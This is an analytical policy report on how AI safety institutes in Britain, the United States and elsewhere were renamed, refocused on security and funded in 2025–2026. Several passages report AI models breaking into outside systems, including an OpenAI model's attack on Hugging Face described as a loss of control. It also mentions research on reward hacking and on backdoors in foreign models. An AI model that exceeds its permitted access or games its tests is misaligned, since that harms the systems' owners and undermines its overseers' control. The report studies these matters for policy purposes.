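Since early 2025, several events have made allies of the United States less sure of its protection. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network to win a deal on minerals. It later made threats against Greenland, a Danish territory. In a March 2026 poll that Bego cites, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to important technology.

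Doubts like these could either lower or raise AI safety funding. Governments might spend more on their own AI and weapons and less on shared safety work. Or they might fund their own testing bodies because they no longer trust the ally to test models and share the results.

Bego's paper supports the first half of the first prediction. She argues that countries will increasingly pay a "sovereignty premium", accepting a more expensive or less mature product from a reliable supplier. The Dutch defence ministry, for example, is building its own cloud for classified data, and Japan has made it a priority to move government R&D money towards dual-use technology. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as ten years earlier, and new technologies took a growing share. The United States has resisted part of this shift. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that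 Washington would take a negative view if European governments excluded American companies from their tenders.

Bego does not make the second half of the claim, that shared safety work would get less money. She sets aside the governance of dual-use technology and describes her conclusions as speculative. Her argument suggests two ways it could happen. A sovereignty premium takes money that a technology ministry could have spent on testing, and a national AI industry competes with safety institutes for the same engineers. She also expects governments and AI companies to become more dependent on each other, and warns that both could feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush systems into use. A government in that position may not want its national champion to face a demanding test.

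The argument for the second prediction starts from the same wish for control. Torsten Reil, a founder of the German defence company Helsing, told an interviewer that Europe should control both the technology and the ethics of its systems, including how much autonomy to accept. A government can hardly enforce its own limit on autonomy if it relies on another country to measure how autonomous its systems are.

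Separate testing bodies would be expensive, though. Suppose three allies each contribute 10 million a year to a joint laboratory, and that testing the latest models costs 6 million:

money left for research, together = 30 − 6 = 24 million

money left for research, separately = 3 × (10 − 6) = 12 million.

The three governments spend the same amount whether they share a laboratory or run separate ones, but separate laboratories have half as much left for research because each repeats the basic tests. The repetition has some value, since three independent results make it easier to catch a mistake. If distrust led each ally to increase its contribution to 14 million, the research budget would return to 24 million. Budget figures would then show a 40 per cent rise in AI safety funding, even though the allies would be funding no more research than with a shared laboratory.

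### Institutes outside the UK and the US

New or larger testing bodies in countries that had come to doubt American help would be evidence for the second prediction. Several allies and partners have testing bodies, but most were set up before those doubts arose.

| Institute | Start | Funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Within the budget of a larger technology agency | Evaluation methods and guidance, with several ministries |
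| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50 million for the university research centre that became the institute | Testing methods and research on safe deployment |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research grants and government projects |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 7.21 billion won for operations in 2025, plus a research programme | Testing, standards and national risk assessment |
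| France | January 2025 | Within the budgets of existing state bodies | Coordinating evaluation and security research |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | Monitoring and testing new AI systems |

Five of the six institutes opened before February 2025, while the United States was promoting such bodies. Dependence on a leading ally explains these five better than distrust of it does. Australia announced its institute later, but it had belonged to the network since 2024 and presented the institute as a way to identify AI risks at home.

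South Korea has the most detailed figures. In 2025 its institute had 7.21 billion won for operations, and the government set aside another 11.585 billion won for a safety research programme, ZDNet Korea reports. Together that is about £10 million, roughly 15 per cent of AISI's funding that year. The operating budget alone is about 6 per cent, so comparisons between countries can differ by a factor of two or more depending on whether they include research programmes. The Korean institute had grown from seven employees to 21 in about half a year. It was also ranking AI risks that could cause a national crisis, as a basis for a national AI security strategy.

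Parliament passed this budget in December 2024, so it does not show how Korea reacted to the doubts of 2025. But Korea has faced an armed neighbour for decades and, as Bego describes, has built a large defence industry with close ties between the state and technology companies. None of that produced a large AI safety institute. The lasting threat seems to have done much more to create military customers than to create public bodies that test AI for civilians.

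Japan is the best candidate for the second prediction. At the end of 2025, its government announced plans to expand its institute towards the size of Britain's. But Japan had also passed its first AI law that year, and models were improving quickly, so the expansion may have little to do with American reliability. Japan was pushing for dual-use research at the same time, which suggests that both predictions can hold for one country, since its government can fund its own weapons, models and tests at once, at least while its total budget is growing.

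Even with its own testing body, an ally can test a new American model thoroughly only if the company provides access and the US government permits it. When the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, a larger institute would not have helped an ally test them. An ally that wanted full independence would need its own models, which cost far more than testing.

### China

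China, by comparison, belongs to none of these alliances and has no stronger ally to follow. Its rival, the United States, restricts the chips it can buy, and the Chinese government responded by paying for domestic chips and models. Bego cites an estimate that about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in AI in China in 2025 came from the government.

The Chinese state also expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces, under a doctrine that Bego translates as "civil–military fusion". The army is both their patron and their customer. The armed forces have experimented with using models from DeepSeek, a commercial AI company, to control drones. A country can therefore move AI towards defence without a NATO target or an American example.

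China sent a delegation to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 but is not in the international network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, state laboratories and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. The association has no published budget of its own. Some of its members publish research on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but without figures for state funding of this research, outsiders cannot tell whether rivalry with the United States has increased the work or displaced it.

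## What changes when AI safety is recast as national security

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes and tied the institutes' work more closely to national security. The change of name affects funding only if the institutes then do different work, or if ministers, legislators and voters accept spending or secrecy that they would otherwise have refused.

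### Securitisation

Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures and money become acceptable. The best-known version of the theory is in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Scholars were then arguing over whether security studies should cover anything besides armies and war. The three answered that almost any issue can become a security issue if the right people come to treat it as one.

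In their theory, a securitising actor, usually a political leader or senior official, tells an audience that something is in danger. The thing in danger, called the referent object, is often a state but can also be an economy, a culture or the natural environment. The audience is whoever the actor needs to persuade. Suppose a president tells parliament that a virus threatens the nation's survival and asks to close the borders without the usual debate. She has securitised the virus only if parliament agrees.

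Buzan and his colleagues call such a statement a speech act, because the speaker does something by saying it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* repeats their examples of betting, making a promise and naming a ship. Unlike naming a ship, which a minister can do alone, securitisation requires an audience that agrees.

The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, finds that the original theory gives only vague criteria for judging whether an audience has accepted a threat. It also discusses cases with several audiences. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but won the vote he needed in Parliament. Likewise, the audience that matters most for a research budget is the one that can release the money.

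Securitisation means arguing that a danger threatens the country's survival, whereas relabelling means describing existing work in new terms. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. A laboratory can rename its study of software errors "national resilience" without anyone arguing that the country's survival is at stake. A prime minister can also convince parliament that hostile AI endangers the country and then pay for entirely new research.

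On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change brought no new work and responded to no new threat, and, unusually, no money depended on it. The stated reason was that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order kept the existing legal definition of AI (Space.com, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). CAISI was renamed CAISSI, but its six tasks are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

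### The speech in Munich

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, announced his institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of ministers, generals and diplomats. His speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, fits the first half of the theory well. He said AI posed risks to "our people, their way of life" and to the country's sovereignty and stability. He warned of state-sponsored hackers who use AI to write malicious code, criminals who stole $25 million by imitating bank officials on a video call, and people who use AI to plan violence.

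His speech came closest to the language of survival when he warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". That danger doesn't require an enemy, so it is a matter of AI safety in the ordinary sense, not AI security.

Kyle asked for almost no exceptional measures. He promised that testing would not keep products off the market. AISI is a directorate of the department he ran, so he could rename it without a vote, and he informed Parliament ten days later. The main departure from openness was that AISI would test models from any country and share the results with allies but not with the public. By the theory's standard, this was a modest attempt at securitisation. It is impossible to tell whether the audience accepted it, because no one with the power to refuse had to decide.

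The change of mandate was more concrete. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the dual-use scientific abilities of advanced models. This collaboration may not have been new, since Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that AISI would "continue" it.

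AISI would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In his letter, Kyle assigned bias to other work in his department, namely AI assurance and a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a television interview reported by Brooksl, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and gave tests of chemical, biological and radiological dangers as examples.

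The claim fits poorly with the institute's 2023 founding paper, which included bias, manipulation and effects on democracy in the scope of early testing. Meyer (2025) added in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects. Kyle can be right only if bias was a small part of the work the institute's scientists actually did.

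### Whether the work changed

AISI's grants are a good check on Kyle's claim because they commit money to named subjects. The institute began the earliest grant programme under its old name. AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. One project, at the Alan Turing Institute, was about AI-made disinformation during security incidents. Most of the others had little to do with hostile states or crime. They covered the training of union workers, the use of AI in court decisions, errors in hospitals, and how AI systems might compete or collude in games. Officials did not drop these subjects when they changed the institute's name. But the call for proposals came before Munich, so the grants are weak evidence of what AISI wanted afterwards.

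The Challenge Fund is better evidence because AISI opened it on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the speech. It offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000. The press release, DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, put national security, misuse and critical infrastructure first. Further down, it announced funding for ways for people to monitor AI systems and intervene when the systems act on their own. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, called alignment and human oversight "key open questions in technical AI safety".

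The AI Security Institute (AISI) emphasised different things to applicants and journalists. In its notice for researchers, *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), it said it had built the fund broadly to support "the overall field of safe AI development". A computer scientist who studied loss of control could therefore apply without adding a hostile hacker to the proposal. The fund's security label was mostly for the public, but only a breakdown of the awards would show where the £5 million went.

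The Alignment Project is the clearest evidence that research on loss of control survived. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intentions and stays under human control. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later reported a total of £27 million. AISI received more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

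Three of the projects give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of incentives to study how an AI system adapts to its users and what it should remember or forget.
- Physicists and computer scientists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

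None of these has a foreign attacker in it. They would have looked equally at home in an institute with "safety" in its name.

Much of the growth from £15 million to £27 million came from outside the British government. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, almost half of the increase, and the other new partners included Microsoft, several charitable funders and the Australian government. The funding may also have been a one-off. AISI had said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, it said on the website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

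Kyle's claim holds up fairly well on loss of control. Meyer had written on the eve of the speech that AISI no longer seemed to be working on AI "running amok", but its grants show that it was still funding such work. Some research on harm to society also continued. In October 2026, AISI's home page featured a study of how chatbots persuade people, next to a comparison of models' hacking abilities. The claim is weakest on bias, which officials explicitly removed. AISI's own scientists may also have moved toward cyber and crime while its grants went elsewhere, and ruling that out would require a count of staff by subject.

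### The American institute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different kind of reason when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing his predecessors of something like securitisation, which means using a threat to justify control over companies. He also promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards", but he wanted to define the threat more narrowly, as weapons, hacking and foreign adversaries.

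The tasks changed accordingly.

| Subject | Announced in 2023 | Announced in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and guidelines | For the safety, security and testing of models | For security, plus help with voluntary standards |
| Tests for danger | New risks in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
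| Discrimination and privacy | Listed | Not listed |
| Foreign AI systems | Not listed | Compare them with American ones and look for hidden backdoors |
| Foreign regulation | Not listed | Guard against "burdensome" rules for American technology |

The word "demonstrable" could matter more than the missing "safety". A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code much more easily than that a future model will escape its developer's control. A strict manager could therefore use the word to turn down research on loss of control.

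Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the change as a turn from reducing long-term risks toward speed and global competition. But Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group lobbies for CAISI's budget, so it had an incentive to stress continuity.

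CAISI's later work supports both of them. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one was about tracking competition with China, and two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. These priorities are very different from the institute's in 2023. Yet any safety researcher would recognize the work of the technical teams described in NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. They test models for chemical, biological and cyber abilities before release. The agent security team also studies reward hacking, in which a model, without anyone attacking it, gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

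NIST also kept a task group on the bias and limitations of generative tools when it dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and universities, FedScoop reported. In both countries, then, officials moved work on bias out of the institute that tests the most advanced models but left some of it in another office.

Most of what Lutnick added concerns the long rivalry with China, and his statement mentions no attack or crisis. The change of government five months earlier is a much better explanation than a geopolitical shock.

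### Why Britain acted in February 2025

The case for a geopolitical shock at first looks stronger in Britain. In the week of the Munich Security Conference, Europe's main security conference, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told European allies that the United States could no longer focus mainly on their security, and Trump agreed with Vladimir Putin to start talks on ending the war in Ukraine. A British minister then announced at the conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

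Kyle, however, mentioned neither Russia nor Ukraine, even though this audience would have welcomed a plan presented as an answer to the war. A new team with the Home Office also takes longer than two days to arrange, and Kyle said he had been working with AISI on these dangers for six or seven months. Russia's full-scale invasion could have had a slower influence, but it came before the institute existed. The crisis gave the announcement a receptive audience but probably did little to shape its content.

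The new American administration better explains what Kyle left out. Trump's government was hostile to programmes on bias and discrimination, and Vice President JD Vance had said in Paris that week that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer saw the new British mission as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Kyle's insistence that AISI would not deal with freedom of speech fits this reading, since online speech was a grievance of the Trump administration and had never been central to the institute. Britain also had a practical motive, as AISI depends on American companies for the models it tests. All this evidence is circumstantial, and no minister has confirmed the explanation.

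Vance was speaking at the AI Action Summit, which ended three days before Kyle's speech. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's main declaration. Kyle told his interviewer that the declaration did not address the national security issues that worried him. An institute with a security mission made that objection look more consistent, so the summit may help explain the timing. It can't explain much else, and if Britain refused to sign to please Washington, the summit is part of the American explanation anyway.

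Hogarth gave the simplest explanation for the new name, saying that AISI's focus had been on security "from the start". The founding paper partly supports him, since it already had security in scope. This explains why the change of name required so little new work, but not why Kyle wanted a new name after fifteen months.

Most likely, AISI's existing research made the change easy, while the new government in Washington made it attractive and influenced what Kyle excluded. Lutnick's statement in June supports this, because he was under no threat from Russia and still dropped the word "safety", gave up work on discrimination and complained about restrictions on speech.

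### Money, secrets and support

Supporters of treating AI safety as national security expect this to protect its budget. Governments that are cutting elsewhere tend to spare security, and some budget rules favour it outright, such as Germany's exemption for protecting IT systems. But the protection covers only work that counts as security, and renaming an institute does not move its funding into a security budget. Both institutes still get their money through civilian departments.

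Access to secrets is a stronger argument, because tests for dangers such as nerve agents require classified knowledge. The agreements with AI companies that NIST (2026) announced in May allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which they would be unlikely to do if it could not keep those models secret.

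The same reasoning can shut out allies, because a government that regards a model as a national security asset has a reason to keep even friendly testers away from it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand models and relies on the goodwill of companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Anthropic told AISI that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not promise that this would last, and said that a country that relies on others'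 technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The national security framing also appeals to politicians who agree on little else. Carson cited support from both American parties, and CAISI survived the repeal of the order that created it. In Britain, a Labour government kept an institute founded by Conservatives. It is hard to know how much the word "security" contributed, since Labour had already kept the institute for seven months under its old name. American politicians have also committed little so far. Carson said Congress still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

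### Secrecy, narrower research and independence

The first objection is secrecy. If AISI finds that a foreign model is dangerous and tells only its allies, outside scientists can't check the finding and the public can't act on it. It is sensible to withhold instructions for making a weapon, but officials can also withhold results because they are embarrassing. Both institutes still publish some findings. AISI has published its estimate that the best openly available models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, including NIST's summary of its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation. But an American agency risks less by publishing the faults of Chinese companies than those of American companies, so what it publishes may not be representative of what it finds.

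Labelling foreign systems as threats also risks creating a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes it, a state takes steps to protect itself, other states can't tell whether the steps are defensive, and all of them end up less secure. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether CAISI looks for weaknesses in Chinese models to warn users about them or to exploit them.

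Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, told Fortune that the narrower mandate risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Kyle replied that other officials would deal with bias. That is reasonable if those officials can test the same models, but AISI gets early access through its own agreements with the companies, and a competition for ideas about fairness provides no such access.

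The security frame has widened in some places. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan also announced plans in October 2026 to amend a cyber security bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The change followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, rather than a geopolitical shock. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Ministers had used the language of danger without asking for the exceptional powers that securitisation is supposed to bring.

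The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about independence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took AISI's work with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using advanced AI in defence. She argued that hackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and that an enemy might extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that officials would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and clear the systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators with no ties to industry. Her criticism was easier to make because the government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as AISI's new name.

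AISI has a partial answer, since it said in its founding paper that it would not declare any system safe. But a general who wants to buy a model can still cite AISI's testing. The dependence on industry that worries Khlaaf is real, but it arises because companies give AISI access voluntarily, and it existed before AISI was renamed. The Alignment Project, the least military of AISI's programmes, takes money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, although outside experts reviewed the proposals. Cutting every tie with industry would probably end AISI's early access to models, unless Parliament gave it the power to demand access.

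Her argument applies more strongly to the United States, where the pressure comes from government as well as industry. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that, in October 2026, the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the aim was better coordination. But CAISI is also supposed to promote the adoption of American AI, and officials who work beside the president's staff may find it harder to report that an American model is unsafe.

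## When AI safety budgets rose, and what raised them

Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year both before and after it dropped "safety" from its name. AISI got a large increase, but not until twenty months after its own name change. By then Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine was in its fifth year, the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into a company's computers. Any of these could have prompted the increase.

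### AISI's budget from 2023 to 2026

The taskforce that became AISI started in 2023 with £100 million in start-up money rather than an annual budget. When the government founded the institute that November, it promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. A steady budget in later years would therefore not indicate a response to a shock.

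For the financial year 2025–26, the science department allocated AISI £66 million, according to ZDNet Korea. That is about a third less than the taskforce's original £100 million, but if that sum was meant to cover two years, annual funding rose by about a third.

In June 2025, NATO members accepted the 5 per cent target and the British government published its spending review. AISI's budget hardly changed in the following year. Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding in 2026, which is again about £66 million.

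In October 2026, John Healey, the chancellor and a former defence secretary, promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to cover, so the increase in the institute's annual budget is unclear.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget, starting from £66 million | Increase |
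|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £186 million | 182% |
| Two years | £60 million | £126 million | 91% |
| Three years | £40 million | £106 million | 61% |
| Four years | £30 million | £96 million | 45% |

Three years is a reasonable guess for the period the money covers. In the same package, the Treasury funded another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years, and the spending review's day-to-day budgets end in 2028–29. The increase is substantial even if the money has to last four years.

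### CAISI's $10 million and $11 million

CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation reduced what the money could buy by about 5 per cent over that time. The statement that congressional negotiators attached to the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI and allows "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI.

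Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), said in *NIST Budget Update* that the fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. That $11 million is $1 million more than Congress's figure. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* helps to explain the difference, because it puts NIST's 2026 spending on AI at $56 million, also $1 million more than Congress's figure.

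| | Congress, 2026 | NIST's figure for 2026 | NIST's request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI work at NIST | At least $55 million | $56 million | $73 million |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | $11 million | $28 million |
| Other AI work | About $45 million | $45 million | $45 million |

NIST probably budgeted a million dollars more for AI than the minimum and counted the extra money as CAISI's. Inflation doesn't explain the difference, since NIST adds its allowance for inflation afterwards. The million is small, but the starting point affects how generous the request looks. The requested $28 million is 180 per cent more than $10 million, 155 per cent more than $11 million, and only 87 per cent more than the $15 million that CAISI had in 2026 if half of its two-year loan is included.

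The request would give the whole $17 million increase to CAISI and let NIST create 34 new AI posts. Total funding for NIST's laboratories would fall 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. AI is the only research programme for which NIST requested an increase beyond inflation. Basic measurement science would lose about $49 million, quantum technology $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose $3 million, even though the administration wants CAISI to test AI models for cyber threats.

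The House bill cuts the laboratories' funding about as deeply. It provides $725 million, $119 million less than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The much larger cut to NIST as a whole, $547 million, comes mostly from removing local projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget.

### The $20 million bill and the $100 million amendment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), drafted in mid-June, would give CAISI a basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, $8 million less than the administration requested for 2027. It would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service pay rules. CAISI would get no power to regulate, and would have to consult the defence secretary, the intelligence agencies and others.

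The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, later said she would have supported the amendment.

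OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that provides machine-learning tools. A day later, Obernolte raised the attack at a hearing with Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. Obernolte called it a "loss of control at OpenAI" and said it underscored the urgency of CAISI's work. He said CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, since it has to recruit people who could earn far more in industry.

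Obernolte had proposed the same $100 million a month earlier, and the attack gave him a better argument for it. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which events create opportunities to advance existing proposals. But this opportunity did not lead to any funding in 2026.

### The Senate bill and the stopgap

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own commerce, justice and science bill on 12 November. The committee's summary lists AI among the fields that the $1.1 billion for NIST should support, but gives no figure for CAISI. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research as a way to make the country more competitive.

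The stopgap law, which expires on 11 December, holds spending near the 2026 level, so CAISI gets roughly $10 million a year. Science funding for the rest of the fiscal year was still unsettled, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Meanwhile, support for AI safety was growing in Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates. They also report that House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to assess the causes when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. This suggests that AI incidents can create political support, but a caucus can't appropriate money.

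### Did war or AI incidents raise the budgets?

The timing counts against war as the direct cause.

| Date | Event | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Not yet founded | Not yet founded |
| 2023 | Rapid progress in AI | £100 million to start the taskforce | Founded in November |
| First half of 2025 | Doubts about American protection, NATO's new target | £66 million for 2025–26 | $10 million |
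| Early 2026 | War with Iran | About £66 million | $10 million plus part of a loan |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No change yet | Calls for $100 million, no new money |
| October 2026 | Websites close because of flaws in PHP | Extra £120 million | Stopgap near the 2026 level |

The events of 2025 had no visible effect on AISI's budget, and neither, for several months, did the war with Iran. The increase came three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is long enough to put a proposal into a Budget. Governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but this was only two days before Healey's announcement, too late to have had much influence.

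Journalists made the connection to AI incidents more explicitly than ministers did. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* discussed the new funding alongside the PHP flaws and a series of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In HM Treasury's announcement, Healey and the other ministers mentioned neither the flaws nor the incidents, and they did not name Russia or Iran. The Treasury referred more generally to "hostile threats" and to dangers to infrastructure, public services and businesses.

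The best evidence that the incidents affected spending is a smaller item in the Budget, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents" (Professional Security, 2026). The unit's job matches what happened at Hugging Face in July and has no obvious connection to the wars in Ukraine or Iran. The government had also just announced plans to cover loss of control in its cyber security bill. Ministers were clearly thinking about AI incidents that autumn, so the incidents probably helped AISI's funding too, but the evidence for that is less direct.

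Dependence on American technology is another plausible cause, since the US government had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. Narayan, the AI minister, said in the Budget announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The US decision was sudden and foreign, so it could count as a geopolitical shock if ministers saw it as a threat to national security. The decision would explain the package's money for British chips and AI companies better than its money for AISI, because a larger testing budget does not give AISI access to a model that the US government withholds.

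A change of chancellor may also have mattered. Healey, a former defence secretary, took the post after the previous Budget and might be more receptive than his predecessor to a request from a security institute. The Budget also included £400 million for army drones, a conventional defence measure that fits the lessons of the war in Ukraine much better than the AISI increase does.

The American request for 2027, by contrast, is better explained by the change of government and the long rivalry with China than by any sudden event. According to Gates and Szakal's timetable, NIST was already preparing its 2028 budget in June 2026, more than a year before that fiscal year starts. The 2027 request would therefore have taken shape in 2025, before the war with Iran and the attack on Hugging Face. Gates and Szakal present the increase for CAISI as a way to carry out Trump's AI plan and secure American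 "dominance over foreign competitors".

Supporters in Congress gave similar reasons in the spring. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent in April, argued that NIST's AI work would help maintain the country's "edge". By summer the debate focused more on danger. Transformer attributes the interest in a stronger CAISI to growing awareness of cyber risks and the government's chaotic response to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. That interest came before July and concerned what models could do, so it was not a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face.

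### Amount and share

AISI's funding rose in 2026, but CAISI's had not risen by early December. Britain's extra £120 million (about $160 million) would cover CAISI's regular appropriation for 16 years.

AISI's share also rose, because no comparable budget is due to grow as fast. Under the 2025 spending plans, defence spending grows by 18 per cent, from about £62 billion in 2025–26 to about £73.5 billion in 2028–29. AISI's budget grows by 45 per cent even if the new money has to last four years. UKRI and the US National Science Foundation are useful civilian comparisons, since they had budgets of about £8.8 billion and $8.8 billion respectively.

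| | Testing money per million of defence spending | Testing money per million for the main civilian science funder |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 (£66 million) | About £1,060 | About £7,500 |
| AISI with an extra £40 million a year | About £1,440 | About £11,000 |
| CAISI, 2026 ($11 million) | About $11 | About $1,250 |
| CAISI, if Congress grants the request ($28 million) | About $26 | About $3,200 |

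The second row uses planned defence spending for 2028–29 and UKRI's average planned budget of nearly £10 billion a year. The last row uses the Senate's draft budgets for defence and the National Science Foundation. All four rows are approximate, but the gap between the countries is far larger than any error. Britain had almost a hundred times as much money for its institute as the United States did relative to defence spending, and six times as much relative to civilian science spending.

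A rising share can also be misleading, because the share rises if the total budget falls. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios said at the July hearing that total federal research funding would decline in 2027. If the budget for NIST's laboratories were cut as requested and CAISI stayed at $11 million, CAISI's share of that budget would rise from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent. If CAISI received the full $28 million, its share would rise to 3.8 per cent, mostly because of the added money.

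### What the new money pays for

The security part of the British package adds up to about £479 million.

| Item | Sum | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165 million | 34% | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, disease monitoring, medical countermeasures |
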